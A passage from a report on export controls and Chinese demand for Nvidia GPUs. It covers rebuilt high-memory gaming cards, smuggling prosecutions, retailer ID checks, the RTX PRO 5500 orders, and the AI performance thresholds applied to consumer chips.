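|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 in China just after the US restriction | 24 GB | Over $2,700 | Tom's Hardware |
| Rebuilt RTX 4090 D, around 2024 | 48 GB | About $2,500 | TweakTown |
| Rebuilt RTX 4090 with liquid cooling, 2025 | 48 GB | $3,400 | TweakTown |
| Rebuilt RTX 4090 D from a data centre, 2025 | 48 GB | Up to $5,500 | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's workstation card | 48 GB | $7,000 | TweakTown |

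Export controls explain only part of this trade. Nvidia could sell the RTX 4090 D to China freely, and a workshop could still make money by doubling the card's memory, because Nvidia charges thousands of dollars more for a card with 48 GB. A similar business could exist in a country with no chip restrictions.

The modification also doesn't change a card's status under the 2023 rule, because neither total processing performance (TPP) nor performance density depends on memory. A regulator could exempt only gaming cards with little memory, but that limit would bind Nvidia, not the workshops that rebuild the cards.

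### Who bought them, and how well they work

The best information about the early buyers comes from a Financial Times report of 10 January 2024. Its sources were two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. The managers said that their main customers were small AI laboratories and "public enterprises" that had not stockpiled data-centre chips before the October 2023 rule. "Public enterprises" could mean state-owned companies or companies listed on a stock exchange; TrendForce describes them as listed companies. The leading Chinese AI companies had already bought A800s and H800s before the rule.

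Cloud companies came later. They rent out cards by the hour, so their customers may be students or small companies who never find out which workshop built the card.

Nvidia told the Financial Times that taking gaming cards apart "is not a viable way to create data center compute clusters for AI". Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, called the practice desperate and compared it to making art with a kitchen knife, AI Business reported. One technical objection was that gaming cards are worse at the high-precision calculations that some training needs. Nvidia does halve the RTX 4090's 16-bit tensor speed when the card adds up its results in 32 bits, which is the usual method in training. The H100 has no such penalty, so it is about six times as fast as the RTX 4090 at this kind of arithmetic, while its TPP is three times as high.

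The other objection was the slow connection between cards, which a workshop can't fix because the AD102 die has no circuits for NVLink. (A later section covers what people have managed to train on such hardware.)

Both objections are sound for training large models but much weaker for inference. Early doubts about the RTX 4090 D were also exaggerated, since it differs little from the RTX 4090 in AI work. One factory manager had told the Financial Times that it was significantly slower and perhaps unsuitable for training language models, but within a year cloud customers were renting 48 GB versions.

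Buyers also give up Nvidia's support. Nvidia does not service or support unlawfully diverted systems, according to CyberMaterial's *3 men charged in AI smuggling plot*, and a rebuilt card is unlikely to keep its warranty even if it was imported legally. Losing that support is a serious problem for a company running thousands of cards, some of which will fail every week. Chinese repair shops provide part of the missing service. Pakistan Today's *China's underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans* describes about a dozen small companies that repair Nvidia's AI chips, mostly H100s that export rules should have kept out of the country. One of them previously repaired gaming cards, which requires much the same skills.

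The sell-off in 2025 suggests that many operators had bought more than they could use. According to the Tom's Hardware article, which 3DTested republished, data centres need to use at least 70 percent of their capacity to make a profit, but less than 20 percent was active. Some operators were selling cards to repay the loans that had paid for them. These figures cover AI data centres in general, not only those with rebuilt cards, but they suggest there were limits to how many gaming cards Chinese buyers would take and how much they would pay.

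### How many cards

Nobody has published a reliable total. The only count comes from one of the factory managers who spoke to the Financial Times. He said his workers took apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.

If all 4,000 were RTX 4090s, they had a combined TPP of about 21 million, or 1,300 H100-equivalents. That is around two-thirds of the arithmetic performance of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3, though with far worse connections between the chips. The factory probably processed fewer than the 48,000 cards a year, or 16,000 H100-equivalents, that this monthly rate implies. Nvidia had reportedly rushed as many RTX 4090s as possible to China before the restriction, so December was probably a peak, and the manager had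 a commercial reason to exaggerate how busy the factory was. However, his was one of several such factories.

The photographs on Tieba show that the trade existed and that one factory had at least a few pallets of cards, but not how long the supply lasted.

A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows a much more industrial operation in 2025. Robotic arms remove the dies from RTX 5090s, machines place them on new two-slot boards, and an automatic inspection system checks the soldering. A company probably wouldn't automate this work for only a few hundred cards. TechRadar's article has "thousands" in its title but gives no count.

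The video is also weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks, because some of the cards in it may have been legal imports. Nvidia had been selling the RTX 5090 D, its version for China, there since early 2025. That card uses the same die as the full RTX 5090 and looks almost identical. TechRadar took the cards in the video for full RTX 5090s and wrongly wrote that Nvidia had not yet released the RTX 5090 D. Shelves full of RTX 5090s in a Chinese factory would be hard to explain without unlawful imports, since that card has been above the 4,800 limit since its release.

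The most detailed reporting on smuggling is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) by Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that normally reviews computer parts. The channel's reporters travelled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, repairers and users. They found repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia offers. They also interviewed a Chinese citizen living in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies, in violation of US law.

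That last interview links the rebuilding of cards to the smuggling. If a workshop in China is going to throw away the board and the cooler, smugglers don't need to bring them. They can carry a chip a few centimetres wide instead of a box the size of a shoebox.

Gamers Nexus estimated the whole black market in AI GPUs at "billions of dollars a year". That includes H100s, which cost many times as much as a gaming card, so the estimate gives little idea of how many gaming cards are involved.

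Gaming cards are still being converted. In 2026 TweakTown reported that RTX 4080s with 32 GB of memory were on the Chinese second-hand market, and thought the scale of such conversions was growing. Exporting an RTX 4080 to China requires no licence, so these cards don't involve smuggling.

### A $300 million smuggling case

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small Californian computer company. Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The servers contained GPUs "commonly used for Super Intelligence (SI) applications", the department's current term for AI. A grand jury had indicted him on 29 September, and the court unsealed the indictment after his arrest, according to IANS's *US man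 charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). He is charged with conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that prosecutors allege Lui and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade between 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with papers that misstated who would use them. According to prosecutors, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. An FBI official said in the US Department of Justice announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

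*RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) reported that both gaming cards are named in the case. The $300 million cannot be taken as the value of smuggled gaming cards, because it would have bought more than 100,000 RTX 4090s at the prices of the time, and nothing else in the case suggests such a number.

The only transaction with a published price suggests that the servers held data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s cost about $13,000 at their launch price, and even at double that price they would account for less than a tenth of the price of such a server. A server with eight H100s is much closer in price. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the period that the prosecutors describe, so they may have named it only as an example of a chip that needs a licence.

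Other large prosecutions concern data-centre hardware. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two others over servers worth $2.5 billion, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. An earlier Florida case, which the department announced in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, involved Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 chips.

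This pattern probably reflects where most of the smuggled computing power is, since one server can replace dozens of gaming cards. It also reflects what investigators can find, because an order for 27 servers leaves invoices, bank transfers and customs declarations that name people, while a traveler with a few graphics cards in his luggage leaves far fewer records. Gaming cards may well make up a larger share of the smuggling than of the court cases.

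### Asking shoppers for identification

At about the same time, a store in the American computer chain Micro Center began to check buyers of gaming cards. A customer at the store, in Tustin, California, wanted a ready-built PC with an RTX 5090, and the manager told him that he first had to show identification and sign a declaration. Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo* (2026) reports that the customer posted a photograph of the form on Reddit and wrote that the store had described the policy as about two days old. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) brought the story to a wider audience on 2 October.

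*离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, describes the form in the most detail. Buyers must give their legal name, address, phone number, email address and government photo ID. They must also state what the card is for, where it will be installed and who will use it, if not the buyer. The store refuses to sell to anyone who intends to export the card from the United States, or resell it for export, to any country.

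That is stricter than the law, which lets people send an RTX 5090 to many countries without a licence. The form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but the government does not seem to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). Micro Center had not explained its reasons when these reports came out. The obvious motive is self-protection, since a signed declaration helps a shop show that it didn't knowingly supply a smuggler. Another Reddit user remembered filling in a similar but longer form at a different retailer in the summer of 2025, so Micro Center may not have been the first.

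It is unclear how much the form would help an investigator. HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the store manager said the hardware could be traced by its serial number and the buyer would be criminally liable. But 快科技 noticed that the form has no space for a serial number, so tracing would work only if the store records the number elsewhere, such as on the receipt. Even then, an investigator would have to find the card in China with its number intact, and a workshop that keeps only the die and memory discards the labeled board and cooler.

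The larger difficulty is the number of sales. Nvidia's data-centre chips go mostly to server manufacturers and perhaps a few hundred large customers, so it can investigate each of them. After an indictment over servers bound for China through Thailand, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Gaming cards sell by the million and pass through a card manufacturer, a distributor and a shop before they reach buyers Nvidia doesn't know.

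One company could order 1,000 H100s at once, as 125 servers with eight chips each. A smuggler would need about 2,360 RTX 5090s to match their arithmetic performance. Together, the cards would have 76 TB of memory, nearly as much as the H100s' 80 TB, and about a quarter more memory bandwidth, so they would be a decent substitute for inference with small models. If shops sold the cards one at a time, no single sale would look unusual.

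The number of cards needed also makes smuggling harder. Someone has to make 2,360 purchases of a card that is often out of stock, pay shop prices, and get the cards across a border in many small lots. Checks like Micro Center's add to that effort, which may be enough to justify them even if a determined buyer can lie on the form. They are most useful against people who buy dozens of cards, and a rule could focus on those buyers without requiring every gamer to show a passport.

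Export checks can only help with cards that need an export licence. The RTX 4080 does not need one, so a Chinese workshop can buy the cards openly, double their memory and put them in servers without deceiving any American shop, manufacturer or official.

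## The RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card ordered by the million for AI

By autumn 2026 Nvidia was offering the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card with the same die as the RTX 5090 gaming card, 84 GB of memory and a cooler that suits a rack. Chinese workshops had already been building similar cards by hand. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Chinese customers had ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500s, and that the largest buyers wanted them mainly for running AI models. Nvidia seems to have designed the card around two US limits, the TPP threshold of 4,800 and a limit on memory bandwidth that dates from April 2025.

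### The limit on memory bandwidth

The H20, Nvidia's data-centre chip for China, has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20s that it had made or committed to buy.

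That wording suggests a limit of 4,000 GB/s, but Reuters later reported a threshold of 1,400 GB/s. The government set the limit in a letter to Nvidia, not in a published rule, so the evidence for the number comes from press reports and Nvidia's later products. Nvidia's next two cards for China had memory bandwidths of 1,344 and 1,398 GB/s, just under the reported threshold.

In July 2025 the government said it would start granting licences for the H20. A card below 1,400 GB/s was still more attractive to sell, because it needed no licence if it also passed the older tests.

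### The cards built to both limits

Most of these cards use the GB202, the largest gaming die of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It has 192 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, of which the RTX 5090 uses 170.

Nvidia advertises the AI speed of Blackwell cards in "AI TOPS". According to a footnote in the data sheet for the RTX PRO 5000, a smaller workstation card, this figure counts 4-bit operations with sparsity, which doubles the dense speed (Nvidia, 2026). To get the TPP, an exporter halves the advertised number and multiplies by 4 bits, so the TPP is twice the advertised number. The RTX 5090, advertised at 3,352 AI TOPS, has a TPP of 6,704.

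The RTX 5090 D, the version for China, has 2,375 AI TOPS and so a TPP of 4,750. Nvidia made the earlier RTX 4090 D by switching off blocks. For the 5090 D, it left all 170 blocks on and limited only the AI arithmetic, so the card lost almost no gaming performance.

The RTX 5090 D kept the full card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. In August 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090 D V2, which has the same AI speed but 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s. Nvidia probably made the change because the bandwidth limit, unlike the limits on TPP and performance density, is not relaxed for gaming cards. Few gaming cards come near that limit, however. The RTX 5080, the next model down, has a bandwidth of 960 GB/s.

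The RTX 6000D, also from 2025, was a cut-down professional card for China with 156 active blocks.

| Card | Released | Active blocks | Memory | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (not for China) | January 2025 | 170 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 170 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 170 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 4,750 |
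| RTX 6000D | Mid-2025 | 156 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | Below 4,800 (inferred) |
| RTX PRO 5500 | September 2026 | 170 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | Below 4,800 (inferred) |

### What is on the card

Nvidia launched the RTX PRO 5500 with a product page and apparently no press release, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*. The card has the same 21,760 ordinary arithmetic units as the RTX 5090. It also has the same 680 tensor cores and 96 MB of cache, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*.

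The differences are on the board, where Nvidia fits 28 memory modules of 3 GB each, using both sides. The memory corrects its own errors. The owner can divide the card into two isolated halves with 42 GB each, which is useful for a company that rents out computing power. The card draws up to 600 watts.

The card's memory bandwidth is 2 GB/s below the reported limit, which is unlikely to be an accident. The RTX 5090 has 512 data lines to its memory, each carrying 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 GB/s (512 × 28 ÷ 8). ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) lists 416 lines for the new card, as does PNY, which makes cards for Nvidia. Lilly suspects a misprint for 448, which would fit 28 modules better. At the RTX 5090's speed per line, 416 lines would carry 1,456 GB/s and 448 lines 1,568 GB/s. Both are over 1,400 GB/s, so Nvidia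 must be running the memory more slowly than on the RTX 5090.

For running language models, the extra memory matters more than the lost bandwidth. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights is too large for an RTX 5090 but fits on one RTX PRO 5500 with 14 GB to spare. Eight of the cards in one server have 672 GB in total. DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, would take up half of that memory in 4-bit form.

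The H20 is a useful comparison because the bandwidth limit was aimed at it. Suppose a user sends the 70-billion-weight model a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. A chip can process the prompt's tokens together, so its speed at this step is limited by how fast it does arithmetic. The prompt takes about 1,400 trillion operations. If the RTX PRO 5500 has a TPP of 4,750, it needs at least 2.4 seconds, and the H20 needs at least 4.7. To write the answer, the chip must read all 70 GB of weights 500 times, once per token, which takes the RTX PRO 5500 at least 25 seconds and the H20 about 9.

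The limit therefore worked as presumably intended, and the new card gives a Chinese buyer slower answers than an H20 would, at least when serving a single user. Serving many users in one batch recovers much of the loss, but each conversation needs its own memory, and 14 GB is not much to divide among them.

### Would it need a licence as a data-centre card?

The summaries of Nvidia's product page by ServerNews and others give the card's core count, memory, bandwidth and power, but not its AI TOPS, so its TPP has to be estimated.

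If Nvidia had not restricted the RTX PRO 5500's tensor cores, the card would have a TPP of about 6,400 to 7,200, based on two other cards with the GB202 die. Nvidia lists 4,000 AI TOPS for the RTX PRO 6000, which has 188 active blocks, and 2,064 for the RTX PRO 5000, which has 110. Those figures give TPPs of 8,000 and 4,128, or about 7,200 and 6,400 when scaled to 170 blocks. The RTX 5090's TPP of 6,704 falls within that range. An unrestricted RTX PRO 5500 would therefore be well above 4,800, and exporters would have to notify the US government before shipping it to China.

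Yet Reuters describes the card as export-compliant. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia limited the tensor cores, as it did on the RTX 5090 D, which has the same 170 blocks. That would put the TPP at or near 4,750. It would also explain why this card, with 170 blocks, performs much like the RTX 6000D, with 156, as Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

Calculating performance density also requires the die area. The usual figure for the GB202 is about 750 square millimetres, while the database entry *NVIDIA RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell Specs* gives 762. The difference doesn't affect any of the results below, which use 750.

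| If the card's TPP were | Performance density | As a workstation card | If marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,704, like the RTX 5090 | 8.9 | Advance notice | Licence |
| 4,750, like the RTX 5090 D | 6.3 | Free | Licence |
| 4,000 | 5.3 | Free | Advance notice |
| 2,368, like the H20 | 3.16 | Free | Free |

At its most likely speed, the RTX PRO 5500 would need a licence if Nvidia sold it for data centres. It would avoid the licence requirement only if its TPP were below about 4,440, and all formalities only if it were below 2,400, which is half the likely speed.

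A licence is now possible, because the government has reviewed applications for chips of this class case by case since January 2026. But the conditions limit sales to China to half of sales in the United States, which would rule out orders on the present scale. If Nvidia made three million cards and sold them only in these two countries, China could get at most one million.

Much therefore depends on whether this is really a workstation card. According to 快科技's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), Nvidia says it designed the card for "rack-mounted workstations" and for teams working on AI agents, physical simulation and graphics. A rack-mounted workstation is a powerful computer kept in a server room and used from a desk elsewhere. The card has up to four sockets for monitors, comes with drivers for professional graphics software and lacks NVLink, which all support Nvidia's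 description. Its error-correcting memory and the option to split the card are useful in a workstation too, but they are also exactly what a cloud company would want. Nvidia also offers blower and liquid cooling, which let an owner pack cards closely together.

ByteDance is buying hundreds of thousands of these cards for AI, not for its designers' workstations. But the card's legal status depends on how Nvidia designs and markets it, not on how a buyer uses it. A strict official could argue that accepting such a large order from a company known for its data centres is itself a kind of marketing for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security has shown no sign of taking this view.

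### Six million orders

The order figures come from unnamed Reuters sources. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of 20 October, cites two people who say the three companies have ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each. Orders from all customers in China exceed six million. One source said Nvidia can make no more than three million cards in 2027 for all customers worldwide. Another said Nvidia had told its partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested.

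The last two figures are hard to reconcile. Five to ten percent of six million is 300,000 to 600,000 cards, which would leave most of a three-million-card production run for buyers outside China. Those buyers have less reason to want the card, because they can get the faster RTX PRO 6000. Perhaps three million is a maximum that Nvidia doesn't expect to reach, or the percentages apply only to the first deliveries.

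Two weeks later Bloomberg, also citing unnamed sources, put the orders at $70 billion. This figure probably covers all of China, while the earlier $35 billion covered only three companies, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* presents the difference as a rise. At $11,000 a card, $70 billion buys about 6.4 million cards, which matches Reuters' total for all of China. Bloomberg's sources expected tens of thousands of cards, or roughly 1 percent of the orders, to arrive over the next few months.

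The two news agencies' totals are compatible, though some of their sources may be the same people. Much less is on the public record. Kwon reports that Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, a third of one percent of six million. Tansun also warned that they might arrive late or in smaller numbers.

Even if the totals are accurate, they probably overstate how many cards the companies would pay for. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has reason to order too much, and may place the same order with several suppliers. The number of cards delivered in 2027 will be a better measure of demand, although production will also limit deliveries. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia planned to send samples in December 2026 and start commercial deliveries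 in the first quarter of 2027.

All three of Reuters' sources said the companies would use the cards mainly for inference. This is plausible because the card has plenty of memory for running models but can exchange data with other cards only through a PCI Express slot. The orders are therefore weak evidence of whether China can train large models on workstation cards.

Chinese buyers would pay $2.40 per unit of TPP for the card, which has a TPP of 4,750. That is about eight times what an RTX 5090 cost per unit at its launch price. In that sense the export limits are working, since ByteDance would be unlikely to pay this much if it could freely buy Nvidia's best chips. But the limits have also shifted demand to a type of card that the 2023 rule was meant to leave alone. Three million of these cards would have the arithmetic performance of about 900,000 H100s.

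### Beijing's change of mind

In 2025, a similar card, the RTX 6000D, sold poorly in China. Kwon writes that customers found it too expensive for its performance. According to Stan, they hoped Washington would soon let them buy something better. The Chinese government, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips, also played a part. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the card.

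All these reasons had weakened by autumn 2026. The US restrictions were still in place, computing power was scarce, and Chinese chipmakers still lacked the machines to catch up. Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China had reportedly doubled.

In late September, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). The article treats this as a signal, short of an approval, that Beijing might allow the purchases. The companies' orders suggest they expected approval, but the orders commit them to little because Nvidia may not be able to fill them. The ministry could also still set a quota.

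Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs, in the words of Stan's headline. The limit of 4,800 dates from 2022, which is old by the industry's standards, and the Rubin GPU has a TPP of about 140,000, or 29 times the limit. Whether the limit is outdated depends on its purpose. If the aim is to keep China a fixed number of years behind, the threshold should rise as chips improve. A fixed threshold makes sense if the aim is to hold down China's total computing power, but then it matters a good deal that nobody has limited the number of cards below it.

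### What happened to the RTX 5090

While orders for the workstation card came in, the RTX 5090, the gaming card with the same die, became very hard to buy. It had launched at $1,999, but by autumn 2026 TechRadar was reporting prices of up to $9,000, and Lenovo and HP had run out of gaming desktops with the card. Tiny Corp, which builds small AI computers out of graphics cards, had stopped taking orders for its Nvidia model. Builders of AI servers were reportedly buying RTX 5090s by the pallet, but the photographs behind that story may have been AI-generated.

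On 10 October an anonymous leaker, MEGAsizeGPU, wrote that "all future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive". Another account published what it said was a factory notice that Nvidia would stop making every version of the RTX 5090, including the Chinese ones. Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, said in Taipei on 16 October that the card had "definitely not been discontinued", but conceded that supply was tight.

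Fisher's denial leaves open how many RTX 5090s Nvidia is still making. Ten days later der8auer, a German overclocker who tests hardware on YouTube, relayed an account from a company that builds cards for Nvidia and didn't want to be named. The company said Nvidia had never told it that the RTX 5090 was discontinued. But it could no longer order the kit of a GB202 die and 32 GB of memory needed for each card, or join a waiting list, which it had done in earlier shortages.

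It is undisputed that the RTX PRO 5500 and the RTX 5090 use the same die, that gaming cards are scarce and that the workstation card sells for far more. It is a good inference, but not an established fact, that Nvidia has moved dies from gaming cards to the workstation card. Both cards need a GB202 with at least 170 working blocks. TechRadar argues that Nvidia's other workstation cards compete less directly for these dies, because the RTX PRO 6000 needs better ones and the RTX PRO 5000 can use worse ones. The price in the Chinese orders is 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price, and an American reseller lists the workstation card at $17,999, nine times the launch price. The additional 52 GB of memory accounts for only a small part of the difference.

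The dates are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Commercial deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500 were not due until 2027, so the cards that Chinese companies ordered could account for the dies missing from shops in October only if Nvidia was already setting dies aside. That is possible, because a die takes months to make and Nvidia had a launch to prepare. The RTX PRO 6000 may also have taken some of the supply.

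The main rival explanation is memory, which was scarce and expensive in 2026. The board maker could get neither the die nor the memory, since Nvidia supplies them together. Whichever part is short, Nvidia earns more by putting it into the workstation card. An RTX 5090 at $1,999 brings in about $62 per gigabyte of memory, before the board maker and the shop take their shares, while an RTX PRO 5500 at $11,400 brings in about $136. Nvidia has not said how it divides the GB202 dies among its products.

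## Phones, laptops and small desktops with neural engines

Nvidia makes all the cards discussed so far, and a buyer has to plug them into a desktop computer or server. Far more people own a phone or laptop whose main processor has its own AI circuits. Most of these processors perform well below the US limits, but some desktop versions can hold models too large for any gaming card.

### What a neural engine is

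A phone's processor combines several smaller processors. The CPU runs the apps, the graphics processor draws the screen, and the neural engine runs neural networks, for example to recognize faces or improve photographs. Makers of Windows laptops call the neural engine an NPU.

Like a tensor core, a neural engine consists mostly of circuits that multiply and add matrices. But a tensor core is part of a graphics processor that can run almost any program, while a neural engine does little except run trained networks. This specialization reduces the energy it uses to fetch instructions and move numbers, which matters in a battery-powered device. However, developers must first convert a model into operations the engine supports, and a new kind of network may need operations it doesn't support.

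For language models, developers often prefer the graphics part of the chip. Apple (2026) credited the AI circuits in the graphics cores of its M6 desktop chip, not the neural engine, with reading prompts faster. RTX Spark, Nvidia's 2026 processor for Windows laptops, has a neural engine fast enough for Microsoft's Copilot+ label, which requires 40 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia mainly promotes the tensor cores in the graphics part, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is an AI "superchip" that will power Windows laptops*. TechSpot's *Apple 2nm A20 Pro can sustain twice performance* reports that the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, also has AI circuits in all six of its CPU cores. A rule that measured only the neural engine would therefore miss much of these chips' AI capability.

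### Why TOPS figures mislead

Makers advertise AI speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The figure means little unless the buyer also knows which number format it uses and whether it assumes sparsity.

The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark as the chip that finally makes local AI* compares RTX Spark's roughly 1,000 TOPS with 38 for the neural engine in Apple's M4 Max. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia counts 4-bit operations with sparsity, as it does for its graphics cards, while Apple counts 8-bit ones. Converting them to TPP gives 2,000 for Nvidia and 304 for Apple, which reduces Nvidia's lead from 26-fold to less than sevenfold. Apple's figure still leaves out the chip's graphics part, which is where Nvidia's figure comes from.

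Two figures for one chip can be just as confusing. AMD lists up to 55 TOPS for the neural engine of its Ryzen AI Halo, a small desktop computer for AI developers, and 61 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its graphics part. If the 55 TOPS are 8-bit operations, as is usual for laptop chips, the graphics part has more than twice the neural engine's TPP (976 against 440). In a footnote, AMD says only that TOPS is a maximum in an "optimal scenario".

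### The chips of late 2026

Apple gives the performance of its newest chips only as multiples of older ones, so their TPP figures here are estimates. Apple's last published figures for neural engines were 35 TOPS for a phone chip in 2023 and 38 for a desktop chip in 2024. The estimates below assume that the next generation stayed at those speeds and that the A20 Pro and M6 then doubled them, as Apple says. Apple puts the M6's graphics performance at more than 8 times that of the M1, which it rated at 2.6 trillion operations per second, and the M5 Ultra's at more than 6 times that of the M1 Ultra, which it rated at 21 trillion. The A20 Pro's graphics estimate is the M6's scaled by the number of graphics cores. The totals leave out the CPU cores.

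| Chip and device | TPP, neural engine | TPP, graphics part | TPP, total | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A20 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro | 560 | 190 | 750 | Not published | 115 GB/s | 2 nm |
| M6, Mac mini | 610 | 330 | 940 | 32 GB | 170 GB/s | 2 nm |
| M5 Ultra, Mac Studio | 610 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 3 nm |
| Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495, Ryzen AI Halo | 440 | 980 | 1,400 | 192 GB | About 256 GB/s | 4 nm |
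| RTX Spark, Windows laptops | At least 320 | 2,000 | At least 2,300 | 128 GB | 300 GB/s | 3 nm |

The A20 Pro's bandwidth is the previous chip's 76.8 GB/s, as reported in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026), plus the 50 percent increase that Apple (2026) announced. AMD's page lists no bandwidth, so the table uses the 2025 version's figure. The 4 nanometre process is also the 2025 version's, as reported in TechRadar's *AMD will launch its first PC in 2026*. The process and bandwidth for RTX Spark come from Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark is here and no, it's not called N1X*. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for developers, has the same advertised AI speed and maximum memory as RTX Spark.

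All five chips are below 4,800, the limit for chips not meant for data centres, and would stay below it even if the estimates were a third too low. Their makers can sell them in China without a licence or a notification.

Some of them would be treated differently if their makers marketed them for data centres. The A20 Pro and M6 would still be unrestricted, and the AMD chip probably would be too, because the limits for data-centre chips start at 1,600. RTX Spark would stay unrestricted only if its dies totalled more than about 725 square millimetres, which would bring its performance density below 3.2. The M5 Ultra would require at least a notification unless its four dies totalled more than about 1,600 square millimetres, twice the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

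### Large memory, slow answers

A gaming card has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory; the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. In the machines in the table, the CPU, graphics processor and neural engine share one pool of memory. This pool uses the type of memory found in phones and thin laptops, which is cheaper per gigabyte than a data-centre chip's HBM but much slower. On AMD's 192 GB version, the owner can assign up to 160 GB to graphics, according to StorageReview's *AMD expands local AI PC portfolio with Ryzen AI Halo developer platform*.

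The 70 GB model from the previous section, which is too large for an RTX 5090, fits easily in a Mac Studio, a Ryzen AI Halo or a 128 GB laptop with RTX Spark. Writing the same answer of 500 tokens takes the M5 Ultra at least 29 seconds and RTX Spark almost two minutes, compared with 25 seconds for the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card and 9 for the H20. (Some descriptions of RTX Spark mention 600 GB/s, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* explains that this is the speed of the link between its two dies.)

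The wait is much shorter with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. A 512 GB Mac Studio can hold the whole model in 4-bit form, which would take at least eleven RTX 5090s. The Mac reads about 18.5 GB for each token, so it could in principle generate 65 tokens a second.

AMD's figures probably come from such a model, or from a small one. In a cost comparison, AMD assumed that the 128 GB version of its machine generates 36 tokens a second during long conversations. At that speed, the chip's memory bandwidth of about 256 GB/s lets it read at most about 7 GB per token. AMD also assumed that the machine processes prompts at 446 tokens a second, so a user who gave it a 128,000-token document would wait nearly five minutes for the answer to begin.

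Serving many users in one batch requires high arithmetic speed, and the M5 Ultra has only about a sixth of the H100's. These desktops therefore suit one person or a small team much better than a public service.

### A year's iPhones in H100s

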